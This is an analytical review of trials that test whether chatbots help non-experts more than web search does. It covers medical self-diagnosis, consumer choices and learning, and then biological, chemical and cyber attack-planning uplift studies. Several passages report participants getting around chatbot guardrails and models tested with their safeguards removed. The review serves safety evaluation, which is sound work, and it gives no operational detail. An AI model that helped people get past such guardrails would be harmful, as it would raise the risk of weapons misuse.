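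## Whether ordinary people use public information better with a chatbot than with a search engine

Someone with a sudden, severe headache can look up the symptoms on a health service's website or describe them to a chatbot. The medical information is public either way, so if one method works better, it is because it makes that information easier to use. Researchers can also recruit far more people for studies of harmless questions like this than for studies of weapons, and can check participants' answers against ones that experts agree on.

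### The Oxford medical trial

Bean, Payne and colleagues tested whether chatbots help people decide what to do about an illness in a trial of 1,298 adults in the UK between August and October 2024. They released a preprint of their paper, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, in April 2025, and *Nature Medicine* published the final version in February 2026.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about everyday illness and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who had not seen those answers, listed the conditions that might explain each case. Participants read a scenario as if they were the patient, chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+)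 or to a control group, whose members could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service (NHS) site. Each group gave 600 answers, with at most two from any participant.

The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models, with no participant in between.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
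|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| Participants using these models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| Control group | under about 48% | about 43% |

The control group was better than the chatbot users at naming conditions. Its odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) were 1.76 times theirs, with a 95% interval from 1.45 to 2.13. The table's 48% is calculated from that ratio. All the groups did about equally badly at deciding what to do next. They were right 43% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing, and tended to underestimate how urgent the case was. This null result is much firmer than those of the small trials described earlier. If every answer is treated as independent, a standard calculation rules out a benefit of more than about 8 percentage points from any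 of the three chatbots.

On their project page, Bean and colleagues write that people are better off with online searches or their own judgement. That is fair for naming conditions, but the trial found no significant difference in the decision itself. The table may also slightly overstate the models' performance. One match with the doctors' list was enough to score, so a model that listed several conditions had more chances to match than a participant, who listed 1.33 on average.

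### Where the exchange failed

Some of the loss occurred because participants did not tell the models enough. In conversation, GPT-4o mentioned a relevant condition in 65.7% of cases, Llama 3 in 67.0% and Command R+ in 73.2%, compared with about 95% when the models were given the whole scenario. The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information the model needed, and only 7 of those participants mentioned further symptoms later. One participant with a gallstones scenario never said where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Doctors question patients because patients often don't know which symptoms matter.

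A larger loss came after the model had mentioned a right answer. In about half of those conversations, the participant's final list included no relevant condition. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions that participants listed, 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than if they had picked at random from the chatbot's suggestions.

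The models also made mistakes. Two people described very similar symptoms of a bleed around the brain to GPT-4o, which advised one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Only one had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, and a layperson could easily miss the importance of that detail. In another conversation, a model gave part of an American phone number and the Australian emergency number, neither of much use to a patient in Britain. Some participants handled errors well and redirected the conversation. One seems to have deliberately withheld a symptom to check the model's suggestions against it.

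Two common shortcuts for testing models would have missed these problems. Bean and colleagues scored the models on 236 exam questions about the same conditions, and in several cases a model got more than 80% right on a topic where its users got less than 20%. They also had GPT-4o play the patient in place of the human participants. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, and their results did not predict which scenarios real people would find hard to diagnose. A developer who uses either method to test a model on a dangerous subject could overestimate how much the model would help an average member of the public.

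The same figures also support a more worrying reading. Participants who copied the entire scenario into the chatbot would probably have seen a relevant condition named roughly twice as often as the control group identified one. If the obstacle was technique, people can learn it, and the easier-access view still holds. But a real patient has no written scenario to copy. The doctors had already chosen the symptoms and put them in plain words, and knowing what to include is much of the skill that a non-expert lacks.

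### Faster choices and unnoticed errors

Copying everything into the tool backfired in an earlier experiment. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) recruited 90 Americans to choose cars for an imaginary delivery business. In each of five tasks, participants compared two sport utility vehicles and picked the one with more cargo space relative to its length. They used either a search engine that returned links or an AI tool built on GPT-3.5. The tool could not refer back to earlier questions, so the experiment did not test the kind of conversation people can have with a chatbot.

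People with the AI tool took an average of 1.6 minutes per task, compared with 3.4 minutes for people with the search engine. They made fewer queries (1.9 against 2.5) but included more in each one. On the first four tasks, which involved popular models, accuracy was similar, at 95.3% with AI and 92.3% with search.

The researchers chose the fifth task because GPT-3.5 tended to get it wrong. It often gave one car's cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down, which made a large vehicle look small. Accuracy was 93% with the search engine and 47% with the AI tool. Of the 51 people with the AI tool, 30 asked a single question, and 23 of those received a wrong answer and accepted it. Most of the 23 had pasted in the instructions. All 11 people who split the problem into four or more queries got it right. Nobody who saw the suspiciously small figure asked about it again. The two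 groups rated the reliability of their results about equally.

In a second experiment, with 120 people and the older GPT-3, some participants saw figures in red when the model's internal probabilities suggested low confidence. This raised accuracy on the task where the model was prone to error from 26% to 53%, or to 58% when high-confidence figures were also shown in green. People checked when they had a reason to, so their mistakes were at least partly due to the lack of a warning.

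The first experiment took place in the spring of 2023, according to the peer-reviewed version of the paper, *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025), so it is dated by 2026. A current chatbot with web access would probably look up the cargo space correctly. But newer models still make errors on harder questions, and a person who can't recognise an error about a car's cargo space is unlikely to recognise one about chemistry.

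### What people learn along the way

A person can answer one question accurately without understanding the subject, which matters if they later have to improvise. In seven experiments with 10,462 participants, published in *PNAS Nexus* in October 2025, marketing professors Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun compared what people learn from chatbots and from web search. Digital Scholarship's *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025) reproduces their theory that a ready-made summary spares people the work of finding and combining sources, leaving them with shallower knowledge even if the core facts are the same.

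Melumad's *Learning With AI Falls Short Compared to Old-Fashioned Web Search* describes experiments in which participants researched a topic using either AI summaries or a standard Google search, then wrote advice on it. In one experiment, 1,501 other people rated the advice without knowing how its writers had done their research. The raters found the advice from chatbot users less helpful, less informative and less trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it, according to infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025).

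Adding links to the chatbot's answers did not fix this. Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy* reports that about 800 people took part in an experiment with a version of ChatGPT that linked to its sources. Only about one in four clicked on any link. The red figures in the car experiment worked better, perhaps because they showed people which number to doubt, whereas a link only lets them read more.

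Melumad and Yun infer that chatbots may be less useful than web search for procedural knowledge (how to do something). If so, this would count against the easier-access view, because following a plan depends on such knowledge. But the raters judged written advice, and nobody had to carry it out. People can follow instructions successfully without learning much from them. Shallow knowledge becomes a problem when the instructions fail, and a chatbot user who is still online can then ask again. PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* adds that the participants' pay did not depend on the quality of their advice, so people with a personal stake might have learned more from either source.

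A smaller experiment had a similar result. Stadler, Bannert and Sailer (2024), in *Cognitive ease at a cost*, randomly assigned 91 university students to research nanoparticles in sunscreen with either ChatGPT 3.5 or Google, then make and justify a recommendation. The students who used ChatGPT put in less mental effort but researched the topic in less depth. Marois et al. (2026), in *Learning and engaging with AI*, also found differences in workload and search strategy, but participants remembered about as much in each condition. They conclude that how people interact with a tool matters more than which tool they use. The two findings may be compatible, since someone can remember as many facts as others do but be worse at connecting or explaining them.

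Research on education is more favourable to chatbots. *The calculator analogy* describes four large meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of many others) from 2025, all of which associate using language models with moderate to large gains in achievement and knowledge. But the evidence behind such averages can be weak. *The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education* pools 12 trials of chatbots as personal learning aids, with 955 students. The average gain was about half a standard deviation, enough to move a typical student from the middle of the class to roughly the top third. However, the reviewers rated the certainty of this result as very low and calculated that a new study could plausibly find anything from a large loss to a very large gain. In *Evaluating a Custom Chatbot in Undergraduate Medical Education*, a trial in which each student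 used both a chatbot and conventional materials, students preferred the chatbot and thought it easier to use, but it did not significantly improve depth or critical thinking.

Experiments that compare chatbots directly with search are a better guide than these educational studies. Students on a course have a syllabus, teachers and an exam to reveal mistakes, and someone researching a subject alone lacks these. The alternative to the chatbot in the educational studies is also often a textbook or a lecture rather than a search engine.

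### Less effort, similar confidence

The experiments agree most clearly that chatbots save effort, as the easier-access view assumes. The car buyers finished in about half the time with a chatbot, and the students found ChatGPT less tiring than Google. Halving the time is fairly close to the saving assumed in the earlier example of 1,000 people, where a chatbot cut research from 80 hours to 30. But the car buyers saved less than two minutes on a simple comparison, which is not a safe guide to the saving on an 80-hour project.

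People's confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. In the medical trial, people who used GPT-4o or Llama 3 named fewer relevant conditions than the control group but were about as confident. GPT-4o users were also more likely than the control group to recommend chatbots to friends and family for medical questions. Misplaced confidence may lead someone to start a risky project, but it also makes them less likely to notice a mistake before it ruins the attempt.

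The results on accuracy conflict, and the type of task seems to explain much of the difference. People using chatbots did as well as people using search when the question had a definite answer and the model answered it correctly. They did worse when the model was wrong, or when they had to decide which facts to mention and which suggestion to believe. The best way to ask also varied. More detail would have helped many of the patients, while the car buyers did better with several short questions than with one long one. A non-expert can't easily tell in advance which approach a problem needs.

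### From symptoms and cars to harmful plans

The medical trial gives some support to the view that chatbots add little to information that is available anyway, since people without a chatbot did at least as well as those with one. But their searches often led them to the NHS website, which is reliable and written by medical staff for the public. People looking for instructions on causing harm have no equivalent. They find contradictory manuals of unknown quality, and a chatbot that sorted through those might help more than one did in the trial, where people could use the NHS website instead. Bean and colleagues also chose common illnesses whose symptoms participants may have recognised, and they warn that results could differ for rare ones.

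The tasks also didn't test troubleshooting, where defenders of the easier-access view expect chatbots to help most. The patients were hypothetical, so nobody could try a remedy and report what happened, and the car buyers and advice writers had nothing to repair. The tenant with the boiler could tell the chatbot what the gauge did after each step, but a trial of one-off questions can't measure how much that feedback helps.

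Experiments that assign people to either a chatbot or a search engine may also understate what a chatbot adds in ordinary life, where people can use both. *Responsible use of generative AI in Chinese vocational education* describes hybrid search, in which a student uses AI to clarify a problem or find the right keywords, then uses a search engine to check the answer against other sources. This habit may be rare, given how few people clicked the links in Melumad and Yun's experiment.

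AI summaries were uncommon in search results when the Oxford team collected its data, but they have since become more common. According to UCLA Anderson Review, users ended their session on 26% of searches with a summary and 16% of searches without one. Some of these users had presumably found what they needed, but others may have accepted the first answer, as the car buyers did. If the Oxford team repeated the trial now, its control group might behave more like its chatbot users.

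The models have changed even more. More than a year passed between the medical trial and its publication in *Nature Medicine*, and the researchers describe their results as a lower bound on what newer models could achieve. They doubt that higher scores alone would help, and their figures support this, because models that named the right condition 95% of the time still left users with worse answers than a search did. A model that asked patients better questions and said clearly which of its suggestions was most likely would directly address both losses. These changes concern how the product conducts a conversation, which companies have strong commercial reasons to improve for everybody.

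Guardrails and secrecy would probably make the exchange harder for someone planning harm. Many participants in the medical trial left out important details even though they had no reason to hide anything. A would-be attacker has to worry that a frank description will trigger a refusal or leave a record for the police, but a vaguer question will get a less relevant answer. They also can't show the chatbot's advice to a friend or a professional, as a worried patient can. Running an open-weight model on a private computer removes some of these problems, but it doesn't help a user who doesn't know which details matter.

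The results might differ for people with more at stake. Bean and colleagues paid each participant £2.25 whether or not the answers were right, and a wrong answer hurt nobody. Someone who had spent months on a plan would have good reason to check each step, which should reduce the blind trust that led the car buyers to so many wrong answers. That person would also search more patiently without a chatbot, so results would improve both with and without one, and the difference might grow or shrink. The average can also hide the few capable users who matter most for misuse. A few of the Oxford participants did question the chatbot, test it and correct it.

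## Whether chatbots help non-experts write better plans

The patients and car buyers in the experiments above wanted harmless answers, but other studies have asked people to play attackers and write plans, or to answer hard questions about dangerous biology, with and without a chatbot. In an early classroom exercise that Gupta and colleagues mention, chatbots gave non-scientists relevant information, but the exercise had no control group. Five later studies had control groups, all of which could use the public internet. The first two found no significant benefit from a chatbot, while two of the next three found that chatbots more than doubled people's scores.

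### The models of 2023

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reports a RAND exercise in which 15 teams of three played groups planning a biological attack. Each team had seven weeks, and each member up to 80 hours, to write a plan for one of four scenarios. Of the 12 main teams, four had only the internet and eight also had one of two unnamed chatbots. Few of these teams were beginners, because RAND suggested that each include a strategist, someone with experience in biology and someone who knew language models.

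Four biologists and four security specialists graded the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless), then met for two days to discuss their disagreements and grade again. RAND combined the two kinds of grade into one score:

**viability = √(biological feasibility × operational feasibility)**

This formula penalises an unbalanced plan. Grades of 9 and 1 give a viability of 3, although their ordinary average is 5.

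Teams with a chatbot scored 3.30 on average, and teams without one scored 3.52. If chatbots made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least that large nearly two times in three. A standard calculation from the 12 scores gives a 95% interval from about 1.2 points worse to 0.8 points better with a chatbot, so the exercise could not rule out a modest gain. The internet-only average was also sensitive to one low score. One of the four internet-only teams spent the first page of its plan disputing the scenario and scored lowest of the four. Excluding that scenario would widen the chatbot teams' deficit from 0.22 to 0.56 points. No plan scored in the range defined as satisfactory.

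The teams' comments help explain the result. One chatbot refused so many detailed questions that its users went back to Google, while the other answered more readily but its users lost time coaxing it and checking its answers. One team thought that its model "just saves time" and that the model offered nothing beyond the published literature. RAND agreed that the worrying answers generally repeated what was already on the internet.

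Three additional teams, all with chatbots, worked on one of the scenarios. Two had operational experience but knew little about biology or language models, and their plans ranked last and third from last of the 15. RAND had no similar team without a chatbot, so the results don't show whether these two would have done worse without one. The third team was skilled at getting around guardrails and earned the highest score, 5.24. But fewer experts graded its plan, and they skipped the discussion that had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. RAND attributed the team's success in biology to careful reading of academic papers rather than to the chatbot.

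### A disputed correction

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly gave half of each group GPT-4 as well as the internet. The students used the ordinary GPT-4, while the biologists used a version that did not refuse dangerous questions. Everyone had up to five hours to answer five research questions, one for each stage of creating a biological threat.

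GPT-4 raised average accuracy by 0.88 points out of 10 for the biologists and 0.25 for the students. Completeness rose by 0.82 for the biologists and 0.41 for the students. People with GPT-4 did not finish sooner or find the questions easier, which counts somewhat against the view that chatbots matter because they save effort. OpenAI called the benefit "at most a mild uplift" because none of the gains remained statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests.

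Researchers correct for multiple tests because running enough of them will eventually produce a positive result by chance. Five measures, five questions and two groups of participants make 50 comparisons. At the usual 5% level, these would produce two or three false positives on average even if GPT-4 made no difference. OpenAI used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. Correcting for all 50 tests would mean counting a result as significant only if chance would produce it less than once in 1,000 times. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the gain in total accuracy would have been significant if that were the only comparison it had tested.

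Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argued that this single test was the right one. The trial's purpose was to find out whether a language model makes people more accurate, so in his view OpenAI had no reason to correct for searching through many comparisons when it hadn't done so. He also noted that on each of the five questions, more biologists with GPT-4 than without it scored at least 8 out of 10, which would have a 1 in 32 chance of happening if each question were a coin flip. On one question, four of the 25 biologists with GPT-4 scored that high, compared with one of the 25 without it.

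Marcus is right that accuracy was the obvious main measure, but his supporting arguments are weaker. The same 50 biologists answered all five questions, so the five results were not independent, as coin flips are. A group that happened to contain better biologists would tend to lead on every question. And if five of the 50 would have reached the high score with or without GPT-4, random assignment would put at least four of them in the GPT-4 group about one time in six. Naming a main measure in advance would have prevented the dispute, and Marcus called for a larger trial with one preregistered test.

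The dispute matters less for non-experts, since the biologists gained more. Marcus concluded that the non-experts, who were students, were less worrying because few of them reached a high score. But the students' model had guardrails, and OpenAI noticed that the students spent a fair amount of time trying to get around them. The trial therefore can't show whether the students gained less because they knew less biology or because their model was more restricted.

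The scoring may also have understated how much chatbots helped. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, pointed out that a participant who missed an early step got no credit for later steps, even correct ones. This rule is reasonable if a missed step would ruin the project, but it could make a chatbot that helped only with later steps seem useless.

The two trials' results are more compatible than their reception suggested. RAND could not rule out a gain of 0.8 points on its nine-point scale, and the gains OpenAI measured on a ten-point scale were about that size or smaller.

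### Large ratios from small groups

Gupta and colleagues list a 2024 trial of Anthropic's Claude 3 model, with 30 experts, that also found no significant uplift. The result for the model two generations later was very different. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

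*Claude 4*, a primer on the models, reports that people with Claude Opus 4 scored 63% and the control group scored 25%, each with a margin of 13 points. It gives the ratio as 2.53. The ratio for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 was 1.70, which implies a score of about 43% if both models were compared with the same control group.

Anthropic had set its limit for acceptable uplift at 2.8 times. It judged an uplift of 2.53 times close enough to that limit that it could not rule out needing its stricter safeguards, known as ASL-3. It released Opus 4 under ASL-3 and Sonnet 4 under the weaker ASL-2.

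With so few people, the ratio is an unreliable basis for that kind of decision. The control group's margin runs from 12% to 38%, so the chatbot group's 63% could be anywhere from about 1.7 to five times as high. A limit expressed as a ratio also becomes harder to reach as the control group improves. If people with ordinary internet access scored 40%, even perfect plans from the chatbot group would be only 2.5 times as good. Anthropic's caution made sense, because the trial was too small to distinguish 2.53 from 2.8 and too little caution could have done much more harm than too much.

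### Novices who outscored experts

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) set out to fix weaknesses of earlier studies, including small groups and reliance on a single model. Their team, mostly from the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, tested 57 biology novices on eight sets of tasks. Ten had backgrounds such as English or philosophy and alternated between working with and without chatbots. The other 47 had studied science or engineering and could program, and each typically did one task, either with or without chatbots. Chatbot users could consult several models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

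In this trial, chatbots made novices roughly three and a half times as accurate, raising their accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. The figure in the abstract, "4.16 times", is a ratio of odds (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), not of accuracy. Novices with chatbots did better than the internet-only group on seven of the eight sets.

Novices with chatbots also beat experts on three of the four question sets that had an expert comparison. On a test of practical virology, novices with chatbots scored 28%, experts 22% and novices without chatbots 5%. The experts could use the internet but not AI, and had 15 to 30 minutes per question. On a molecular biology test, experts did better, scoring 33% compared with 25% for novices with chatbots.

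The internet-only group's 5% score on the virology test may not be much better than guessing. People had to identify every correct statement in a list, and anyone who missed one got no credit. Random guessing would succeed about 6% of the time with four statements and 0.1% of the time with ten. Any real help looks very large as a multiple of such a low score. But the chatbot users also did better on a second measure that gave credit for partly correct answers, so strict scoring doesn't fully explain the gain.

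Novices with chatbots often did worse than the chatbots alone, as in the Oxford medical trial. On the molecular biology test, the best model scored 49% without a human, about twice the score of novices using such models. Most participants tried to verify what they were told, but those who deferred more to the models tended to do better. The opposite was true for the car buyers, because their model was wrong about the one fact that mattered. A novice can't know in advance whether deferring to the model will help. Even when novices with chatbots said they were completely confident, they were right only about 45% of the time, compared with 35% for novices without chatbots.

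Novices rated explanations and help finding information as most useful. An analysis of their written responses suggested that correcting major errors may have contributed more, although the estimate was very imprecise. If that is correct, it supports Hadley's and Klempner's emphasis on what a chatbot does after something goes wrong.

The exception among the eight sets was a long design task in virology, where the internet-only group scored 58% and chatbot users 53%. Zhang and colleagues had given every participant the key published paper, and think this made the task more about reading than searching for information. They also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to help, so this result is weaker evidence than the others. Still, it counts against the idea that chatbots are most useful for explaining a manual the reader already has, since participants did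 just as well without one, though their technical backgrounds probably helped.

Guardrails seemed to hinder few people. Nearly 90% of chatbot users did not indicate any difficulty getting past them. That figure includes both people who easily got around a refusal and people who never received one. Many of the tasks also resembled exam questions, which there is less reason to refuse than requests for help with an attack.

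### Writing a plan and revising one

The trial by Gupta and colleagues at Amazon is the largest of the five, with 527 non-experts who wrote attack plans across four weapon categories. Its design separates two kinds of help that earlier trials mixed together. The participants worked in three groups:

| Group | First session, six hours | Second session, four hours |
|---|---|---|
| Crossover | Wrote a plan with a search engine | Revised the same plan with the model |
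| Control only | Wrote a plan with a search engine | Did not take part |
| Model only | Wrote a plan with the model | Did not take part |

Uplift in writing is the difference between the model-only group's plans and all the plans people wrote with a search engine. It matters for someone who starts with nothing. Uplift in revising is the change in the crossover group's plans between the two sessions. It matters for someone who already has a plan and wants to find its weaknesses.

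At least two technical specialists and two operational specialists graded each plan. Facilitators first removed remarks such as "the LLM told me" so that graders wouldn't know who had used the model. A gain on any measure counted as material only if it passed the study's threshold in both writing and revising.

Only the radiological plans met this standard, and the technical gains were clearest in plans that people wrote from scratch. The biological and nuclear plans showed no material uplift. In the chemical plans, the model helped people revise the operational parts but did not improve the science. In at least one category, the model significantly improved plans in one task, either writing or revising, and significantly worsened them in the other, so a trial that tested only one task could easily have reached the wrong conclusion.

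Gupta and colleagues do not claim to know why only the radiological plans showed material uplift, and they made investigating it a high priority. The quality of the model's instruction can't be the whole answer, because graders rated it as expert-level about as often for chemical plans (69%) as for radiological ones (68%). The radiological plans had one technical stage fewer than the chemical and biological ones, which might have made complete plans easier to improve, but this would not explain gains within a single stage. Amazon meanwhile changed the model's training and its content filters, and a repeat test no longer showed material uplift.

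The measure of revising, unlike the measure of writing, can't separate the model's effect from the effect of extra time. No group revised its plans with a search engine, so the crossover group's gains include whatever people would have achieved with four more hours and a second look at their work, which can be a lot. A fourth group that revised without the model would have solved this problem. The radiological finding is better supported than the chemical one because it also rests on a comparison between people who had the same amount of time.

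Gupta and colleagues also excluded anyone with substantial training, partly so that the ability of people who could already plan an attack would not be mistaken for uplift. Random assignment already prevents that mistake, since trained people would appear in both groups. The exclusion fits company rules about non-experts, but it leaves out the kind of participant who gained most in OpenAI's trial.

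### Why the results grew

The trials used different scales, so the table also shows each gain as a share of the scale's full range. These shares are only roughly comparable because a point may be harder to earn on one scale than on another.

| Trial | Participants | Task | Model's guardrails | Gain as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues | Teams, most with some biology experience | Full attack plan | On | −3% |
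| OpenAI, students | 50 students | Five research questions | On | +3% |
| OpenAI, biologists | 50 biologists | Five research questions | Off | +10% |
| Anthropic, Opus 4 | Groups of 8 to 10 | Acquisition plan | Off | +38% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Mostly exam-style questions | On | About +12% |
| Gupta and colleagues | 527 non-experts | Full attack plan | Before Amazon's later changes | At least 10% in one category of four |

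Measured this way, the growth is smaller than the change from "no effect" to "four times" suggests. The gain in Zhang and colleagues' trial is only slightly larger than the one OpenAI's biologists made two years earlier, but it looks much larger as a multiple because the novices started close to zero. Anthropic's result stands out on either scale, but it comes from very few people.

Better models probably explain much of the remaining growth. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found that AI systems mostly scored below human experts on published biology tests in early 2023 but later clearly exceeded them. Anthropic's trial also supports this explanation, since Opus 4 had a larger effect than Sonnet 4 on the same task. But newer models don't guarantee large gains. Amazon's trial, published in July 2026, found material uplift in only one category, though it applied a stricter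 rule than the other studies did.

The type of task matters too. Models do best on questions with definite answers, such as exam questions, whereas a full plan requires many decisions that depend on one another. Guardrails probably explain part of RAND's null result, since its teams complained about refusals. They probably also explain part of the difference between OpenAI's students and biologists.

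The effect of time is harder to assess. RAND's internet-only teams had up to 80 hours per member, enough to find much of what a chatbot could have provided. In Zhang and colleagues' trial, however, chatbot users' scores rose on most tasks as they kept working, while the internet-only group's scores hardly changed. RAND's teams included members who knew some biology, so they may have been better able to use the extra time.

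The gains in these trials are mainly gains in using public information, because the control groups could search the same public internet and models are trained mostly on public text. None of the trials shows that a chatbot gave people secret information, though some gains may be exceptions, since Anthropic trained Claude 4 partly on non-public data from third parties. Non-experts with only the internet scored 5% and 25%, so they turned little of the available information into correct answers by themselves. This is evidence against the strongest version of the available-anyway view, in which people do equally well with a search engine or a chatbot.

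### Whether a higher grade means a workable plan

A plan can get a much higher score, such as 63%, and still contain an error that would make it fail. Anthropic's specialist testers thought Opus 4 substantially increased risk at some stages of acquiring a biological weapon. But The Stack, a technology news site, quotes the company as saying that both Claude 4 models made "critical errors that would have prevented real-world success for many actors".

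Amazon's graders judged each stage of a plan as if all the earlier stages had succeeded. This helps show where a model is useful, but it exaggerates how much a gain at one stage improves the whole plan. If a plan has five stages, each with a 60% chance of success, the whole plan has about an 8% chance. If a chatbot raises one stage to 75%, a large gain by Amazon's standard, the whole plan's chance rises to only about 10%.

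The graders also estimated the chance that each complete plan would work, and the two panels disagreed widely. For biological plans that people wrote or revised with the model, technical specialists put the average chance of mass casualties at 2.6% and operational specialists put it at 19.6%. Each panel may have been most aware of the obstacles in its own field. Both figures are also hard to reconcile with the record of past plots. In the database that Gupta and colleagues used, none of 89 biological plots and none of 42 radiological plots caused 100 or more casualties, yet the graders gave the radiological plans a 21% chance of mass casualties. Either the participants planned much better than real plotters, which seems unlikely after six to ten hours, or people who grade plans on paper overestimate how likely they are to work.

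Chatbot users' higher scores may also partly reflect longer answers. OpenAI suspected that people with GPT-4 scored higher on completeness partly because models write down every detail, while someone using a search engine may find a detail but not record it. In Zhang and colleagues' trial, chatbot users' responses were longer and slightly less clear, and often seemed to contain text copied from the model. Pasting in a correct paragraph improves a person's document, but may not make them any more able to follow it.

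In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, published by RAND almost two years after RAND's own null result, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that assessments which rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier create a false sense of security. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. His case shows that practical obstacles don't stop everyone, and that written information is sometimes enough for a persistent amateur. But he succeeded before today's chatbots existed, and one success doesn't show how many others failed with the same information.

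Only a laboratory test can show whether better written answers lead to better laboratory work. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports a laboratory trial of 153 novices, in which models from mid-2025 gave no statistically significant advantage on the most demanding measure. Yet models of about the same age had more than tripled novices' accuracy on Zhang and colleagues' written tasks.

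## Whether chatbots help non-experts carry tasks out

To test whether a chatbot helps people carry out a task, and not just describe it, researchers have to provide equipment, wait for weeks and check the results. In two trials with about 150 participants each, people did laboratory work in one and tried to hack computers in the other. Neither trial found a significant increase in the share of people who completed a whole sequence of tasks, but in both, people with chatbots seemed to get further in the early stages.

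### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Hong and colleagues ran the laboratory trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. Most of the 153 novices were undergraduates. They worked alone, with harmless or low-risk materials, on five tasks that use some of the skills needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence. For each task they received a goal and an inventory that included irrelevant supplies, but no instructions, so they had to work out the method and materials themselves. They could try each task as often as they liked. The 25 people who left early or missed too many sessions counted as not having finished.

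Three of the tasks formed the core sequence, and the main question was how many people would complete all three. The study also reported results for an intermediate goal in each of four tasks.

| Task | Intermediate goal, internet only | Intermediate goal, with chatbots | Finished, internet only | Finished, with chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handling tiny volumes of liquid | – | – | 78% | 82% |
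| Growing human cells (core) | 64% | 75% | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 24% | 29% | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 13% | 13% | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 9% | 18% | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | – | – | 6.6% | 5.2% |

In the trial's main result, four of the 77 people with chatbots completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without them. The absolute difference between the two success rates is more informative than their ratio. Success was 1.4 percentage points lower with chatbots, with a 95% interval from 9.9 points lower to 6.9 points higher. This rules out anything like the 21.6-point gain that the researchers designed the trial to detect. The trial does not rule out the rough doubling of the success rate that they expected, because the interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62. Much of the surprise was how hard both groups found the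 tasks.

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 forecasters before the results were known, and found the same mistake. The group included specialists in biosecurity and virology. The median prediction was 12% success without chatbots and 27% with them. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, were the most accurate, at 8% and 16%. The 17 virologists were the least accurate, at 30% and 40%. They may have forgotten what it is like to be a beginner, though the comparison is noisy because the groups were so small.

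Because so few people finished the core sequence, Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model. It estimated that chatbots make a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% probability that the effect is positive. Its estimate for the core sequence was 1.32, even though fewer people completed the sequence with a chatbot than without one, because the model draws on the other tasks and assumes that the effects on all of them are related. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial. The overall estimate is a reasonable best guess and makes a very large effect unlikely, but it doesn't establish that chatbots helped.

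The clearest gain was in growing cells. Chatbot users succeeded about six days sooner on average, and those who succeeded needed a median of three attempts, compared with four for successful participants without chatbots. Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 80% succeeded with chatbots and 63% without. That difference was statistically significant on a one-sided test, which can detect improvement but not harm. It would be borderline on a two-sided test, which can detect either, and the researchers did not correct for testing several tasks.

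### Three attacks on practice systems

RAND's cyber trial ran from September 2025 to January 2026. Its 157 participants included novices and people with technical backgrounds. Aguirre and colleagues gave them three challenges, each a series of questions that together made up an entire attack on a practice system. Participants with AI access could use leading models of the time, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

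Access to AI generally made no significant difference to how many people completed an attack. On the easiest attack, it raised completion by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. RAND suggests that AI may have a "skill-levelling" effect, helping the least skilled most, but describes the evidence as limited. That caution is justified. If half the participants were novices, each group had only about 39 of them, and the 18-point gain could have a margin of error of up to 22 points. The 13-point gap between novices and technical participants would be even less certain.

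Results from a hacking competition suggest the opposite. SecurityBrief's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) describes a three-day event run by the company Hack The Box, with 120 teams that used AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) and 958 that did not. Experienced teams became much more productive with AI, while less skilled teams had weaker outcomes. But this was not a randomised trial, so the teams that used AI may have differed from the others in other ways. It is unclear whether novices or skilled people gain more from AI in hacking.

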